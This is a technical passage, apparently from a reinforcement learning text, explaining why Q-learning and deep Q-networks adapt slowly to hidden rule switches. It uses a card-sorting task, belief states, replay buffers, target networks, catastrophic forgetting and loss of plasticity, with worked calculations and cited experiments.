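In the next episode, only the value of the last step changes. The agent expected a reward of 1 and got 0, so with α = 0.1 the value falls to 0.9. Each earlier step is updated while the step after it still has a value of 1, so its own value stays the same. In the second episode, the value of the step before the last is updated toward 0.9 and falls to 0.99. The change moves back one step per episode, and each update passes back only a tenth of the new difference. The step five places from the reward first changes in the fifth episode, and then by only 0.1⁵, or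 0.00001.

Write v_k(n) for the value k steps from the reward after n episodes. The update is

v_k(n + 1) = 0.9 v_k(n) + 0.1 v_{k−1}(n)

with v_0 = 0. For the last step this is the familiar decay of 0.9^n. For earlier steps, v_k(n) equals the probability of getting fewer than k successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.1. Half of the old value is gone after 7 episodes one step from the reward, 17 episodes two steps away, 27 at three steps, 37 at four and 47 at five. Each additional step costs another ten episodes, or 1/α. Discounting would scale the values down but leave these times the same, because each value would shrink from a lower starting point by the same proportions.

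A higher learning rate shortens the lag, but only up to a point. At α = 0.5, the value five steps away takes nine episodes to halve. Even at α = 1, it takes five episodes, because one-step updates carry the change back only one step per episode if the agent always travels forwards.

Outdated values can fall more slowly in an open grid than along a path, because neighbouring squares can keep each other's values high. Suppose the exit has lost its reward, but two adjacent squares still have high values, and the best-rated move in each is to step into the other. With γ = 0.97 and α = 0.1, each update moves a square's value a tenth of the way towards 97% of its neighbour's equally outdated value. This lowers the value by only about 0.3%, so it takes roughly 230 updates of each square to halve the values, unless the agent finds a better move first.

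*Multi-step returns* shorten the chain. The agent adds up the rewards from several steps, instead of just one, before using the estimated value of the state it has reached. With three-step returns, the agent updates the value five steps from the end using the value two steps from the end, which it updates directly from the missing reward. The earlier value therefore halves in 17 episodes instead of 47. With five-step returns, the agent updates all five values directly from the missing reward, and they halve in seven episodes.

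*Eligibility traces* have a similar effect without a fixed number of steps. The agent keeps a marker for each recent state and action, and each marker fades by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When an outcome differs from the estimate, the agent corrects the marked values at once, in proportion to their markers. On the path, with λ = 0.95, the first unrewarded episode lowers the value five steps away by 0.1 × 0.95⁴ = 0.08, compared with 0.1 at the last step. That value has halved after about eight episodes.

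Both methods have drawbacks. A longer return covers more steps, so the estimates are noisier if rewards or movements are random. Those steps may also include exploratory moves that the best policy would never make. Q-learning is meant to estimate the value of choosing the best actions from the next step on, so versions with traces often cut the traces off at an exploratory move. This loses part of their benefit when the agent explores most.

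van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, measured the backward spread of a changed reward in a 25 × 4 grid with an exit at each end. At first, one exit paid 4 and the other paid 2, and with γ = 0.97 it was best to head for the first exit from most of the grid. After the agents had finished learning, the researchers cut the first exit's reward to 1. They then let the agents train only in a small area around that exit, behind a one-way passage, so that the agents could discover the change but not visit the rest of the grid. Finally, they let the agents train everywhere and tested how often they reached the better exit from the middle. The score counts training steps, weighted by the share of tests that the agent still failed.

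Q-learning needed the equivalent of 39,520 steps of complete failure to adapt, while Sarsa with λ = 0.95 needed 14,920. Traces may not account for the whole difference, because Sarsa also updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes, whereas Q-learning uses the best available one. Agents that started on the changed task with no training needed more steps, 68,250 for Q-learning and 30,090 for Sarsa, so the old values helped somewhat. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the trained Sarsa agent's figure from 14,920 to 134,820. These figures are averages over 10 runs.

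An agent that learned a model of the grid scored 0. It stored where each move led and the reward it gave, and recalculated all the values from this model at every step. After it saw the lower reward near the first exit, its values in the middle of the grid were correct before it went back there. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), which extends this test, describes the required ability as applying new reward information to parts of the task the agent has not visited recently. Standard Q-learning cannot do this because it updates a state's values only when it acts in that state.

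A model alone was not quite enough. When van Seijen and colleagues gave an agent the same kind of model but let it update only its current state's value at each step, the score rose from 0 to 1,720. That was far below Q-learning's score, but the agent again had to travel through the grid before its old values changed.

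## Why one value table cannot serve several hidden rules

A higher learning rate shortens the lag after a switch, but the agent's state still leaves out the rule. The card-sorting table has one row of four values for the card with two blue triangles, but the correct pile for that card is different under each of the three rules. The pile with the highest value is therefore wrong under at least two of them.

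Qin and colleagues write the correct pile as the product of a matrix that describes the card, with one column for each attribute, and a vector that represents the rule by selecting one of the columns. Q-learning on this task receives the matrix but not the vector.

### The rule as a hidden part of the state

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the expected reward for each action in each state. Its defining property is that, given the current state and action, knowing earlier states does not improve predictions of the next state or reward (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*).

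Card sorting lacks this property if the state is only the card. Suppose the rule has a 1 in 20 chance of switching before each trial, and the agent has just sorted an unambiguous card by colour and been right. The next card shows two blue triangles. Judging from the card alone, matching it to the blue balls has a 1/3 chance of being correct. If the agent also remembers the previous trial, it can put the chance at 95%.

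Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, model such problems as a *hidden-mode MDP*, where a mode is what we have called a rule. Each mode is an ordinary MDP. All modes have the same states and actions but can differ in their rewards and in how states follow one another. The agent sees the state but not the mode, which changes with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's actions. Their main example is a lift whose modes are a morning rush, an evening rush and a quiet period. In these terms, card sorting has three modes and 64 states, and the reversal task has two modes and one state.

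A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of the *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that may not identify the state. Choi and colleagues convert a hidden-mode MDP into a POMDP by treating each pair of mode and visible state as one hidden state. Card sorting then has 3 × 64 = 192 hidden states. Each pile has one fixed reward in each hidden state, but the agent can distinguish only the 64 cards, and its table has rows only for those.

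This model does not fit the actual experiments perfectly. When blocks last exactly 20 trials, the chance of a switch depends on the position in the block, so the hidden state must also include that position, which brings the number of hidden states to 3,840. In the clinical test, correct sorts trigger the next rule, so the participant's actions affect the mode. Choi and colleagues' agent estimates the mode from how states follow one another, but in card sorting the sequence of cards gives no clue to the rule, so the agent must use the rewards.

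### Why the best policy depends on history

Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a robot that must find its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. If it reacts only to what it currently sees, it makes the same move in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it has to remember what it has done and seen.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) shows that an agent without memory can earn arbitrarily less reward than one with memory. Its example has two states that look identical to the agent. In one, action A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, where action B earns R and moves it back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once and then loses R on every step. An agent that chooses between A and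 B with equal probability averages zero. An agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake and then earns R on every step, but it has to remember its last action.

In card sorting, the useful part of the history is the evidence about the current rule. An agent can summarise it in a *belief state*, which here means a probability for each of the three rules. If b(i) is the current probability of rule i, and x_ij is the probability that rule i gives way to rule j before the next trial, the new probability of rule j is

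b′(j) = Σ_i b(i) × P(feedback | rule i) × x_ij / P(feedback)

The sum runs over the three rules, and x_ii is the probability that rule i stays in force. Suppose the rules start with equal probabilities, and each of the other two rules is equally likely to follow a switch. The agent puts two blue triangles with the blue balls and is wrong. That rules out colour for this trial and leaves shape and number at 1/2 each. After allowing for a possible switch, the probabilities are 2.5% for colour and 48.75% each for shape and number.

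The next card, a single green triangle, matches the red triangle in both shape and number. That pile has a 97.5% probability of being correct, although the agent still doesn't know which rule applies. Feedback of "right" leaves its beliefs for the following trial unchanged, because shape and number predicted it equally. The third card, three green triangles, matches the red triangle in shape but not in number. If the agent puts it there and is right, the probability of shape for the next trial rises to 95%.

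Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the history about the current hidden state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classical consequence that the best policy using only the belief state is as good as the best policy using the whole history. In card sorting, such a policy needs the probability of each rule and the current card. The agent must also know, or have learned, the possible rules and how often they switch. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) points out that feedback alone does not specify the rule in its card-sorting test for language models. The models can read all their earlier trials but must still infer the rule.

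Adding the raw history to a table is impractical. Each trial combines one of 64 cards, one of four piles and one of two outcomes, which gives up to 512 possibilities. Twenty trials allow up to 512²⁰ histories, a number with 55 digits. Even a table that included only the previous trial, along with the current card and pile, would need 512 × 64 × 4 = 131,072 entries. Padakandla and colleagues likewise conclude that once the environment can change, a fixed policy based on the current state may no longer be best, but searching all history-dependent policies is intractable.

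If the rule switched at regular intervals, the agent could use a clock instead of the history. For example, if the rule always cycled through colour, shape and number in blocks of 20 trials, a policy that repeated every 60 trials could sort every card correctly. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) develops a version of Q-learning for such repeating policies and gives an example in which they outperform every fixed policy. For card sorting, the table would have 60 × 256 = 15,360 entries, and a single block of a different length would put the clock out of step with the rule.

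### The most a fixed choice per card can earn

A *rule-blind policy* always makes the same choice in a given visible state, whichever rule is in force. If all 64 cards are equally likely and the three rules are in force equally often, the policy's best possible score depends on how often the same choice is correct under more than one rule.

| Correct piles under the three rules | Cards | Share of cards | Best fixed choice scores |
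|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Exactly two the same | 36 | 9/16 | 2/3 |
| All different | 24 | 3/8 | 1/3 |

For the 36 cards in the middle row, there are three ways to choose which two attributes agree, four piles they can point to, and three other piles for the remaining attribute. The best average score is therefore

1/16 × 1 + 9/16 × 2/3 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 9/16 = 56.25%

This is slightly more than the 1/2 that an agent earns by always sorting by colour, because on 12 cards shape and number match the same pile and colour matches a different one. Choosing between piles at random can't raise this maximum. The agent's actions in card sorting don't change the hidden state, so a random mixture scores the weighted average of the fixed choices it contains. A coin toss helps in Singh and colleagues' example because the agent's actions there do change the hidden state.

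*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that finding the best policy based only on the current observation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Card sorting is an easy case because we can choose the best pile for each card separately.

Singh and colleagues also proved that when part of the state is hidden, Q-learning's values converge to averages over the hidden states behind each observation. This requires the agent to follow a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, with learning rates that never increase and meet the usual conditions. With γ at 0 and random sorting, the values for the single green triangle would approach 2/3 for the red triangle, 1/3 for the green stars and 0 for the other two piles. For two blue triangles, the values of three piles would each approach 1/3. More training brings the values closer to these averages, not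 to the correct values for the current rule.

The theorem doesn't directly cover an epsilon-greedy agent, whose policy changes as its values change. If the agent tries a pile more often while that pile is rewarded, its average for the pile is weighted towards the rule that rewards it. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* also reports that the learned values depend on how the agent behaves during learning.

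The ceiling also depends on the cards. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a version of the test in which a card shares at most one attribute with any key card, so no two rules select the same key card and the ceiling falls to 1/3. The hard version of the test for language models adds background colour as a fourth rule and includes a condition without ambiguous cards. If each of the four rules selects a different one of four options, a fixed choice would score 1/4, the same as chance.

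However, a table that keeps changing is not a fixed policy and can exceed the ceiling. Its values retain some information about recent rewards, so they act as a crude memory of the rule. In blocks of 1,000 trials, even an agent that cleared its table at every switch could score about 0.90. The possible gain is much smaller in short blocks. If each block's rule is drawn at random and the agent learns about each card separately, it can average at most (17.3 × 9/16 + 2.7)/20, or about 0.62, in blocks of 20. To reach that score, it would have to make the best fixed choice on the 17.3 new cards in an average block and sort the 2.7 repeats correctly.

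### Why the tested agents fell far short

The agents in Qin and colleagues' experiment scored close to 1/4, so they had not learned even the best fixed choices. The hidden rule alone therefore does not explain their results.

The probability that a particular card appears at least once in a block of 20 trials is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or about 27%. When it does appear, the agent usually tries only one of the four piles. An agent that sorts at random updates a particular table entry on average once in 256 trials, or about 13 blocks, and another rule may be in force by the next update.

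Each update also changes only one of the 256 entries. If the agent puts two blue triangles with the blue balls and is right, it has enough information to sort all 64 cards until the next switch. But the table does not represent colour as a feature that cards share, so the values for two blue stars do not change, and the agent may put that card anywhere.

To estimate how long an agent that averages its rewards would take to approach 9/16, we can start with one of the 36 cards on which two rules agree. One pile is right two-thirds of the time and another is right one-third of the time. After ten tries of each, spread over different blocks, the better pile has the higher average about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. An agent that then chose the pile with the highest average for every card would score about 0.55. Ten tries of every pile for every card take at least 2,560 trials, or 128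 blocks. A long run should therefore bring an averaging agent close to 9/16, and scores that stay near 1/4 suggest the runs were short or the settings kept the values from settling.

### Relearning a rule that has come back

An agent with one table also has nowhere to keep the values for an old rule while it learns a new one. Padakandla and colleagues point out that Q-learning updates the same values after a change, so it replaces the old policy. Choi and colleagues call this "memoryless" learning, because the agent has to start again even if the environment returns to conditions it has already learned. Choi (2000) starts from this problem in the thesis *Reinforcement learning in nonstationary environments*, which is about ways to store what an agent learned earlier.

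The reversal task shows the effect most simply. Suppose option A is rewarded, then B, then A again, in blocks long enough for the values to settle. At the start of the third block, A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 1. Neither value shows that A used to be rewarded. With learning and exploration rates of 0.1, the agent needs an average of 28 trials to change its preference at this reversal, as it did at the first and will at the hundredth.

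In card sorting with long blocks, suppose the rule switches from colour to shape and back. The two rules agree on 16 of the 64 cards, so the agent can keep its choices for those, but it has to relearn the other 48 after each switch.

A block of 20 trials is too short for results under a new rule to replace all the values learned under earlier ones. By the end of a block, the agent has seen about 27% of the cards during that block. It last saw another 20% in the previous block, 14% in the block before that, and the remaining 39% even earlier. The table therefore mixes results from different rules without recording which rule produced each one.

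### What happens when the agent can see the rule

If the ceiling comes from leaving the rule out of the state, adding the rule should remove it. The larger table has 768 entries, and updates under one rule don't affect the entries for the others, so the agent can also resume learning about a rule where it left off.

The drawback is that each combination of card and rule appears only once in 192 trials on average. An agent that remembers every result and never picks the same wrong pile twice for a combination would sort about 79% of cards correctly after 500 trials and 96% after 1,000, even when the rule changes every 20 trials, compared with about 29% for an agent that clears its table at every switch.

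Fangnon and Ramirez-Rangel (2024) ran a comparison of this kind with deep networks in *Adaptive Deep Q-Networks for Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments*. They gave one DQN the card's colour, shape and number, and gave another the same inputs plus an integer identifying the current rule. The rules changed at random. The table shows the percentage of correct sorts.

| Training episodes | Random choice | DQN without the rule | DQN with the rule |
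|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.35 | 38.93 | 41.14 |
| 500 | 24.66 | 52.56 | 71.42 |
| 1,000 | 25.34 | 57.90 | 77.19 |

The rule made little difference at first, when both networks still had most of the task to learn. After 500 episodes, the network with the rule was 19 percentage points ahead and well above the 56.25% ceiling. This supports the diagnosis, but Fangnon and Ramirez-Rangel also gave that network extra neurons and did not report the spread across repeated runs.

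The paper describes its agent as adapting to rule changes "without explicit notification", but the rule is part of the agent's input. The experiment therefore measures how well a network uses a rule it is given, not how well it discovers a hidden one. A perfect agent that sees the rule would score 100%. Judging from the win counts, the percentages seem to cover the whole run, including early mistakes, which would explain some of the agent's shortfall.

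The accuracy of the DQN without the rule rose from 39% over about 3,300 trials to 58% over about 33,000, so a standard network can climb far above chance on card sorting if it trains for long enough. The 58% is slightly above the rule-blind ceiling. The network may have followed the current rule to some extent because its weights kept changing, but an uneven mix of cards or rules could also have raised the score.

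## What a deep network changes

A table has to learn about each card separately, but a network can learn about many cards at once. A network that has learned where red, green, yellow and blue cards go can sort a new blue card correctly. This should help in short blocks, because 20 trials include each colour about five times but leave out most of the 64 cards.

Whether it helps depends on how the network receives the card. Qin and colleagues' network had one input per attribute, with a value from 1 to 4, and no input for the key cards. It could not compare a card's colour with a key card's colour, so it had to learn "match the colour" as four separate associations, one for each colour. An agent that learned about each colour separately would make an average of 1.5 wrong guesses per colour, or six in all, even if it knew that only colour mattered and never repeated a wrong guess.

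The number codes cause further trouble. Take the simplest network, in which each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant. The agent puts two blue triangles with the blue balls, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to raise the value of that choice. In the code, triangles are 1, two is 2 and blue is 4. The card with three red crosses has the codes 3, 3 and 1, so the two cards have nothing in common. But the adjustment also raises the value of putting the red crosses with the blue balls, by this fraction of the original change:

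(1×3 + 2×3 + 4×1 + 1) / (1² + 2² + 4² + 1) = 14/22 = 64%

Suppose the network instead has 12 on/off inputs, one for each possible colour, shape and number, and no constant. The same reward has no effect on the red crosses, but it raises the value of the blue pile for all 37 cards that are blue, show triangles or have two figures. Under the colour rule, this is correct for the 16 blue cards and wrong for the other 21. Later trials can correct the mistake, because shape and number do not reliably predict the reward.

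With the colours coded as 1 to 4, the simple network could only fit a straight line to each pile's values, even with unlimited practice under the colour rule. It would sort red and blue cards correctly, but put green cards on the red pile and yellow cards on the blue pile. A hidden layer removes this limit. Three hidden units that switch on at different points can produce any four values for the four colours, and Qin and colleagues used 12. However, the network has to find suitable weights by trial and error, and an agent that guesses earns only about five rewards before the rule changes. More layers or units would not give the agent more rewards to learn from, which may be why larger networks did no better.

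Qin and colleagues' estimate that learning takes more than 256 trials comes from the number of entries in the table. It therefore applies better to the table than to the network, which might need fewer or more trials depending on how good its code is.

### Old trials in the replay buffer

A standard DQN also trains on stored experience. Once a buffer of size N is full, each new trial replaces the oldest one, so n trials after a switch, trials from the new block make up n/N of the buffer. The table compares two buffer sizes. For the last row, the agent trains on 32 random samples after every trial.

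| | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the new block after 20 trials | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Share from the new block after 1,000 trials | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trials until half the buffer is new | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Blocks of 20 trials in a full buffer | 500 | 50,000 |
| Expected training samples from the new block during its 20 trials | 0.67 | 0.0067 |

With the smaller buffer, the network draws 640 training samples during a block, and on average fewer than one of them comes from that block. With the larger buffer, it would draw one sample from the current block about every 150 blocks.

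When blocks are this short, the buffer holds trials from all three rules. About a third of them come from earlier blocks with the current rule, but nothing in a stored trial shows which rule was in force. The network's best fit is therefore an average over the rules, like the one a table approaches after long training. A large buffer turns the changing task into a stable one, but performance on that stable task cannot exceed the rule-blind ceiling of 9/16.

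In long blocks, the buffer delays the change of preference. Suppose a buffer of N trials contains only trials from before a noiseless two-option reversal, and the agent keeps trying both options at the same rates as before. A network that fitted the buffer perfectly would value the old favourite at 1 − n/N and the other option at n/N after n trials of the new rule. The values cross at N/2, which is 5,000 trials for the smaller buffer, compared with about 28 for a table with a learning rate of 0.1.

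*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a buffer that keeps everything. After k episodes, the newest episode makes up 1/k of the data. The analysis assumes that the network has already minimised its error on the earlier episodes, so the old data initially have no net effect on the weights. The newest episode does affect them, but initially with only 1/k of the strength it would have on its own, which is a thousandth after 1,000 episodes. In a task with delayed rewards, changes in the estimated value of later states also affect the weights. In a buffer of fixed size, each new item's share stops shrinking once the buffer is full.

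Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, makes the agent draw recent experience more often. An item of a given age has the weight

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

and the chance of drawing it is proportional to this weight. With T = 1,000 and a minimum weight of 0, the last 20 trials supply about 4% of the samples, compared with 0.2% under uniform sampling from 10,000 trials. With a minimum weight of 0.1, they supply about 1.4%, because the many old trials still count for something. Wu and colleagues report better learning in simulated robot control and Atari games. Those benchmarks have fixed rules, so the results do not show how much the method would help after an unannounced switch.

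A buffer can also be too small. It makes learning less dependent on the order of events and lets the network learn from each event many times. Clearing the buffer helped Luo's DQN after a switch, but Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that emptying it periodically did serious harm on tasks with fixed rules, where the old experience was still correct.

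### The delay from the target network

The target network adds a separate delay when rewards come several steps after an action. The main network learns from a missing reward immediately, but its values for one step earlier depend on the target network's frozen estimate. Those values cannot reflect the change until the agent next copies the main network's weights to the target network.

Suppose the agent copies the weights every 10,000 updates, and an exit five steps away stops giving a reward. The value of the last step can change immediately, but the value of each earlier step can change only after one more copy. The value five steps away therefore starts to change after the fourth copy, 30,000 to 40,000 updates after the agent begins to learn about the missing reward. This assumes that each value changes only through its own updates. In practice, shared weights may spread part of the change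 sooner, or spread it to the wrong states.

Some designs instead move the target network's weights a small fraction of the way towards the main network's at each update. If that fraction is 0.1%, half of the old difference remains after about 690 updates. In a bandit task such as card sorting, the target network should not affect which pile the agent prefers. Updating the target network faster would not bring recent trials into the buffer, so the delays from the target network and the buffer need separate remedies.

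### When old trials help

Old experience is useful if the old rule comes back and the network can tell when it applies. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues showed this in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (2021), using a DQN model of *extinction*, the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward stops. In animals, the behaviour often returns when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the behaviour, which psychologists call *renewal*.

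The simulated agent moved through a T-shaped maze using camera images. For 300 trials under red light, the left arm gave a large reward. For the next 300, the light was white and both arms gave the same small reward. The light was then red again for 300 trials, but the left arm no longer gave the large reward. Walther and colleagues compared a buffer of 5,000 steps with one of 150.

With the large buffer, the agent kept turning left for about 50 trials after the light turned white, then gradually stopped. When the red light returned, it started turning left again. With the small buffer, it stopped turning left sooner, and the preference did not return. The renewal score is the number of left turns just after the red light returned divided by the number at the end of the white phase, minus 1. It was 0.59 with the large buffer and −0.14 with the small one.

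The large buffer still held red-light trials while the agent learned under the white light. The network had to fit both sets, so its later layers came to represent the two lights differently. The small buffer soon held only white-light trials, and new learning overwrote the old behaviour. In a second maze, where the agent had to avoid a punishment zone, the researchers tested a finer range of buffer sizes. Renewal was almost absent with small buffers and reliable with buffers above 4,000 steps, provided the exploration rate was about 0.3. With little exploration, the agent kept following its old path even under the white light, so renewal could not occur.

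Renewal brought the agent no reward in these experiments because the old reward had not returned. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (Kappel and Cheng, 2025) tested a case where renewal would bring reward. The reward was in the left arm under white light, moved to the right arm under blue light, and moved back to the left arm when the white light returned. An agent with a buffer that stored all its experience recovered its preference for the left arm immediately.

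Their other experiments show why this would not work in card sorting. When the light stayed the same after the reward stopped, extinction overwrote the original behaviour and there was no renewal. The agent had stored its old trials, but it had no visible cue to separate them from the new ones. Renewal also disappeared when the agent could replay only its last five trials, even though the lights were clearly different.

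In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) similarly argue that when agents adapt from a record of past events, old evidence can become misleading and then useful again when an earlier rule returns.

### Stale values, forgetting and loss of plasticity

A deep agent can perform badly after a switch for three reasons that look similar on a graph of its rewards.

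After the reward rule changes, a deep network's value estimates may be out of date because its weights and stored trials mostly reflect the old rule. The network can still learn, and performance should recover as the agent collects enough new evidence.

*Catastrophic forgetting* means that training on a new rule destroys what the network learned about the old one. A table loses its old answers one at a time, but a network can lose them for all the blue cards after training on a few, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Sharing weights also helps the network learn a new rule quickly, so networks that adapt fast often forget fast too. The loss shows when the old rule returns and the agent has to learn it again.

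*Loss of plasticity* is a declining ability to learn anything new. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a newly initialised network's. Researchers can test for this by training an old network and a fresh one on the same new data. If only the fresh network learns well, the data cannot be the cause of the old network's poor learning.

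Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use a more direct measure. At various points in training, they add random offsets to the network's own outputs and train it to produce the altered outputs. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that disappears within a fixed number of steps:

P = (error before − error after) / error before

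If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The targets always lie close to the current outputs, so the initial error stays about the same throughout training and measurements from different stages are comparable.

Loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain the card-sorting scores. An agent losing plasticity would learn well at first and then get worse with each new rule. Qin and colleagues' network never did well, and the one that Fangnon and Ramirez-Rangel trained without the rule improved over roughly 33,000 trials.

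### How networks stop learning

Nikishin and colleagues described a related problem, the *primacy bias*, in which a network fits its earliest experience so closely that it cannot make good use of later experience. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC is a method for continuous movements that, like a DQN, learns Q-values from a replay buffer.

In one experiment, the agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In another, the agent made nine updates per step and performed badly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to an untrained copy of the agent, which learned quickly. The stored experience therefore contained enough information, but the old network could no longer learn from it.

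The remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights periodically while keeping the buffer. For SAC, the researchers reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, and the average of the middle half of its scores rose from 501 to 656. For DrQ, which learns from images, the same average rose from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, SPR's score rose from 0.380 to 0.478 when they reset only its last layer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the network could train on the stored experience.

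Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested much longer sequences of tasks. In one experiment, they paired ImageNet's 1,000 image classes to make a series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the average difficulty stayed the same. Standard networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. The researchers reset the weights into the network's two output units at every change of task, so the network did get some information about the switches.

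A second series, which used handwritten digits, had no such signal. The network received 60,000 images with their pixels rearranged one way, then 60,000 with them rearranged another way, and so on for up to 800 tasks. Accuracy rose over the early tasks and then steadily fell. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the hidden units output zero for every image by the end. The weights feeding these dead units receive no updates, and dead units in the first layer could not recover in this experiment.

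Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO agents to make a simulated ant walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The standard agent did well until the first change, then got worse with almost every later one. A version with better optimiser settings lasted longer but also declined. Both results are averages over 100 runs. When the friction never changed, the standard agent improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode. An agent can therefore lose plasticity without an abrupt change. Even in a fixed environment, a reinforcement learning agent's training data changes as its behaviour changes.

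These experiments involved many tasks or millions of steps, and the researchers say the problem may not occur over a small number of tasks. When they taught a network 100 image classes, five at a time, earlier training helped for the first 40 classes. The network later fell behind one trained from scratch, ending 5% below it. An agent that already struggles after its first few switches probably has a different problem.

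The decline in the digit experiment came with more dead units, larger weights and less variety among the hidden units. Large weights can slow training. If many units produce similar outputs, the network has fewer distinct features to build a new answer from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these mechanisms do not always occur together.

Wu and colleagues propose a theoretical explanation for the loss of variety, based on a matrix that describes how adjusting the network for one example affects its outputs for others. With random initial weights, a large enough network can almost certainly adjust its answers to all the examples independently. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, where each new stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. If the matrix loses rank, some combinations of corrections become impossible to make directly. They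 also propose a second cause, the weakening influence of new data. *AltNet* still describes the precise cause as unknown.

### What the remedies treat

Dohare and colleagues found that *continual backpropagation* prevented most of the decline. During normal training, this method occasionally replaces one of the least-used hidden units with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the network's answers at first. On the 5,000th image task, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network that started from scratch. For the walking ant, the researchers combined the method with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty also helped on its own, but it had to be so strong that it kept the agent from finding better ways to walk.

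Continual backpropagation does not protect what the network learned under old rules. It measures a unit's usefulness on current data, so it may replace a unit that would be useful when an earlier rule returns. The researchers suggest a longer-term measure of usefulness but did not test one.

The evidence is mixed on normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range. In Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment, online normalisation improved early performance but made the later decline steeper. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested layer normalisation and periodic resets on three simulated movement tasks, adding random noise to the agent's observations or actions. They trained SAC agents for a million steps, with five random seeds per condition.

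Resets, layer normalisation and the two combined all improved final performance on the two harder tasks, though at one noise level on the hardest task all versions performed about equally. None of them helped on the easiest task. Across tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, and resets alone beat the combination at all three noise levels. With noisy actions, the combination beat resets alone. Adding layer normalisation to resets therefore does not reliably help, although five seeds are too few to settle small differences.

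Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that the main problem in the hardest noisy settings was Q-values growing out of control, rather than gradual loss of plasticity. This growth can happen when a network overestimates an action's value and then uses that estimate as a target for further training. The growth can also cause severe loss of plasticity, but a low score alone does not show which problem came first. The experiments had no rule switches, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that face a hidden rule.

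The table shows which failure each remedy addresses. Some entries are inferred from how the method works, because few experiments have measured all three failures together.

| Remedy | Stale values | Forgetting an old rule | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller buffer, or clearing it at a switch | Helps | Makes it worse | No direct effect |
| Drawing recent trials more often | Helps | May make it worse | Helps, according to Wu and colleagues |
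| Large buffer and a visible cue to the rule | Slows the first adjustment | Helps | No direct effect |
| Resetting the network but keeping the buffer | Old data remain | No protection beyond the stored trials | Helps |
| Continual backpropagation with L2 regularisation | No direct effect | No protection | Helps |
| Layer normalisation | No direct effect | No direct effect | Mixed evidence |

Resetting the network is a poor remedy for a hidden rule change. If 99.8% of the buffer comes from before the switch, a fresh network will mostly relearn the old answers. Clearing the buffer too would remove the old data, but the agent would have to start again with no experience. *AltNet* describes a less disruptive version that keeps several networks and resets one at a time, so the others can continue to guide the agent. This reduces the drop in performance after a reset, but the networks still learn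 from outdated data if they all train on the same old trials.

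## How rule switches relate to distribution shift and generalisation

Resetting a network can restore its ability to learn, but it does not prepare the network for a rule it was not trained on. Research on generalisation is about preparing agents for unfamiliar conditions, but most of it deals with changes other than a switch in the reward rule. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives.

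Under *covariate shift*, the agent sees some inputs more or less often, but the correct response to each input stays the same. A player sorting cards by colour faces covariate shift if the dealer starts using only cards with four figures. So does a robot that starts a maze from a different corner.

Under *concept shift*, the inputs look the same but the correct responses change. An abrupt rule switch is a pure case. Each of the 64 cards appears as often as before, but a switch from colour to number changes the correct pile for 48 of them.

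A *change of dynamics* alters what an action leads to. If someone locks a door in the maze, the step that used to lead through it now leaves the robot where it was. The exit still gives the same reward, but the best route to it may change.

A change of dynamics can also reverse the correct action in a familiar state, as happened in Catch when Luo swapped the controls. Run and Ding distinguish changes by which part of the agent's experience they undermine. After a reward switch, the agent has to reinterpret its feedback. A change in transitions makes its records of what followed each action out of date, and after a remapping of the controls, a recorded action no longer produces the same movement.

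An agent can detect covariate shift without any rewards because the inputs look different, but a new sorting rule changes only the feedback, so the agent needs rewards to detect it.

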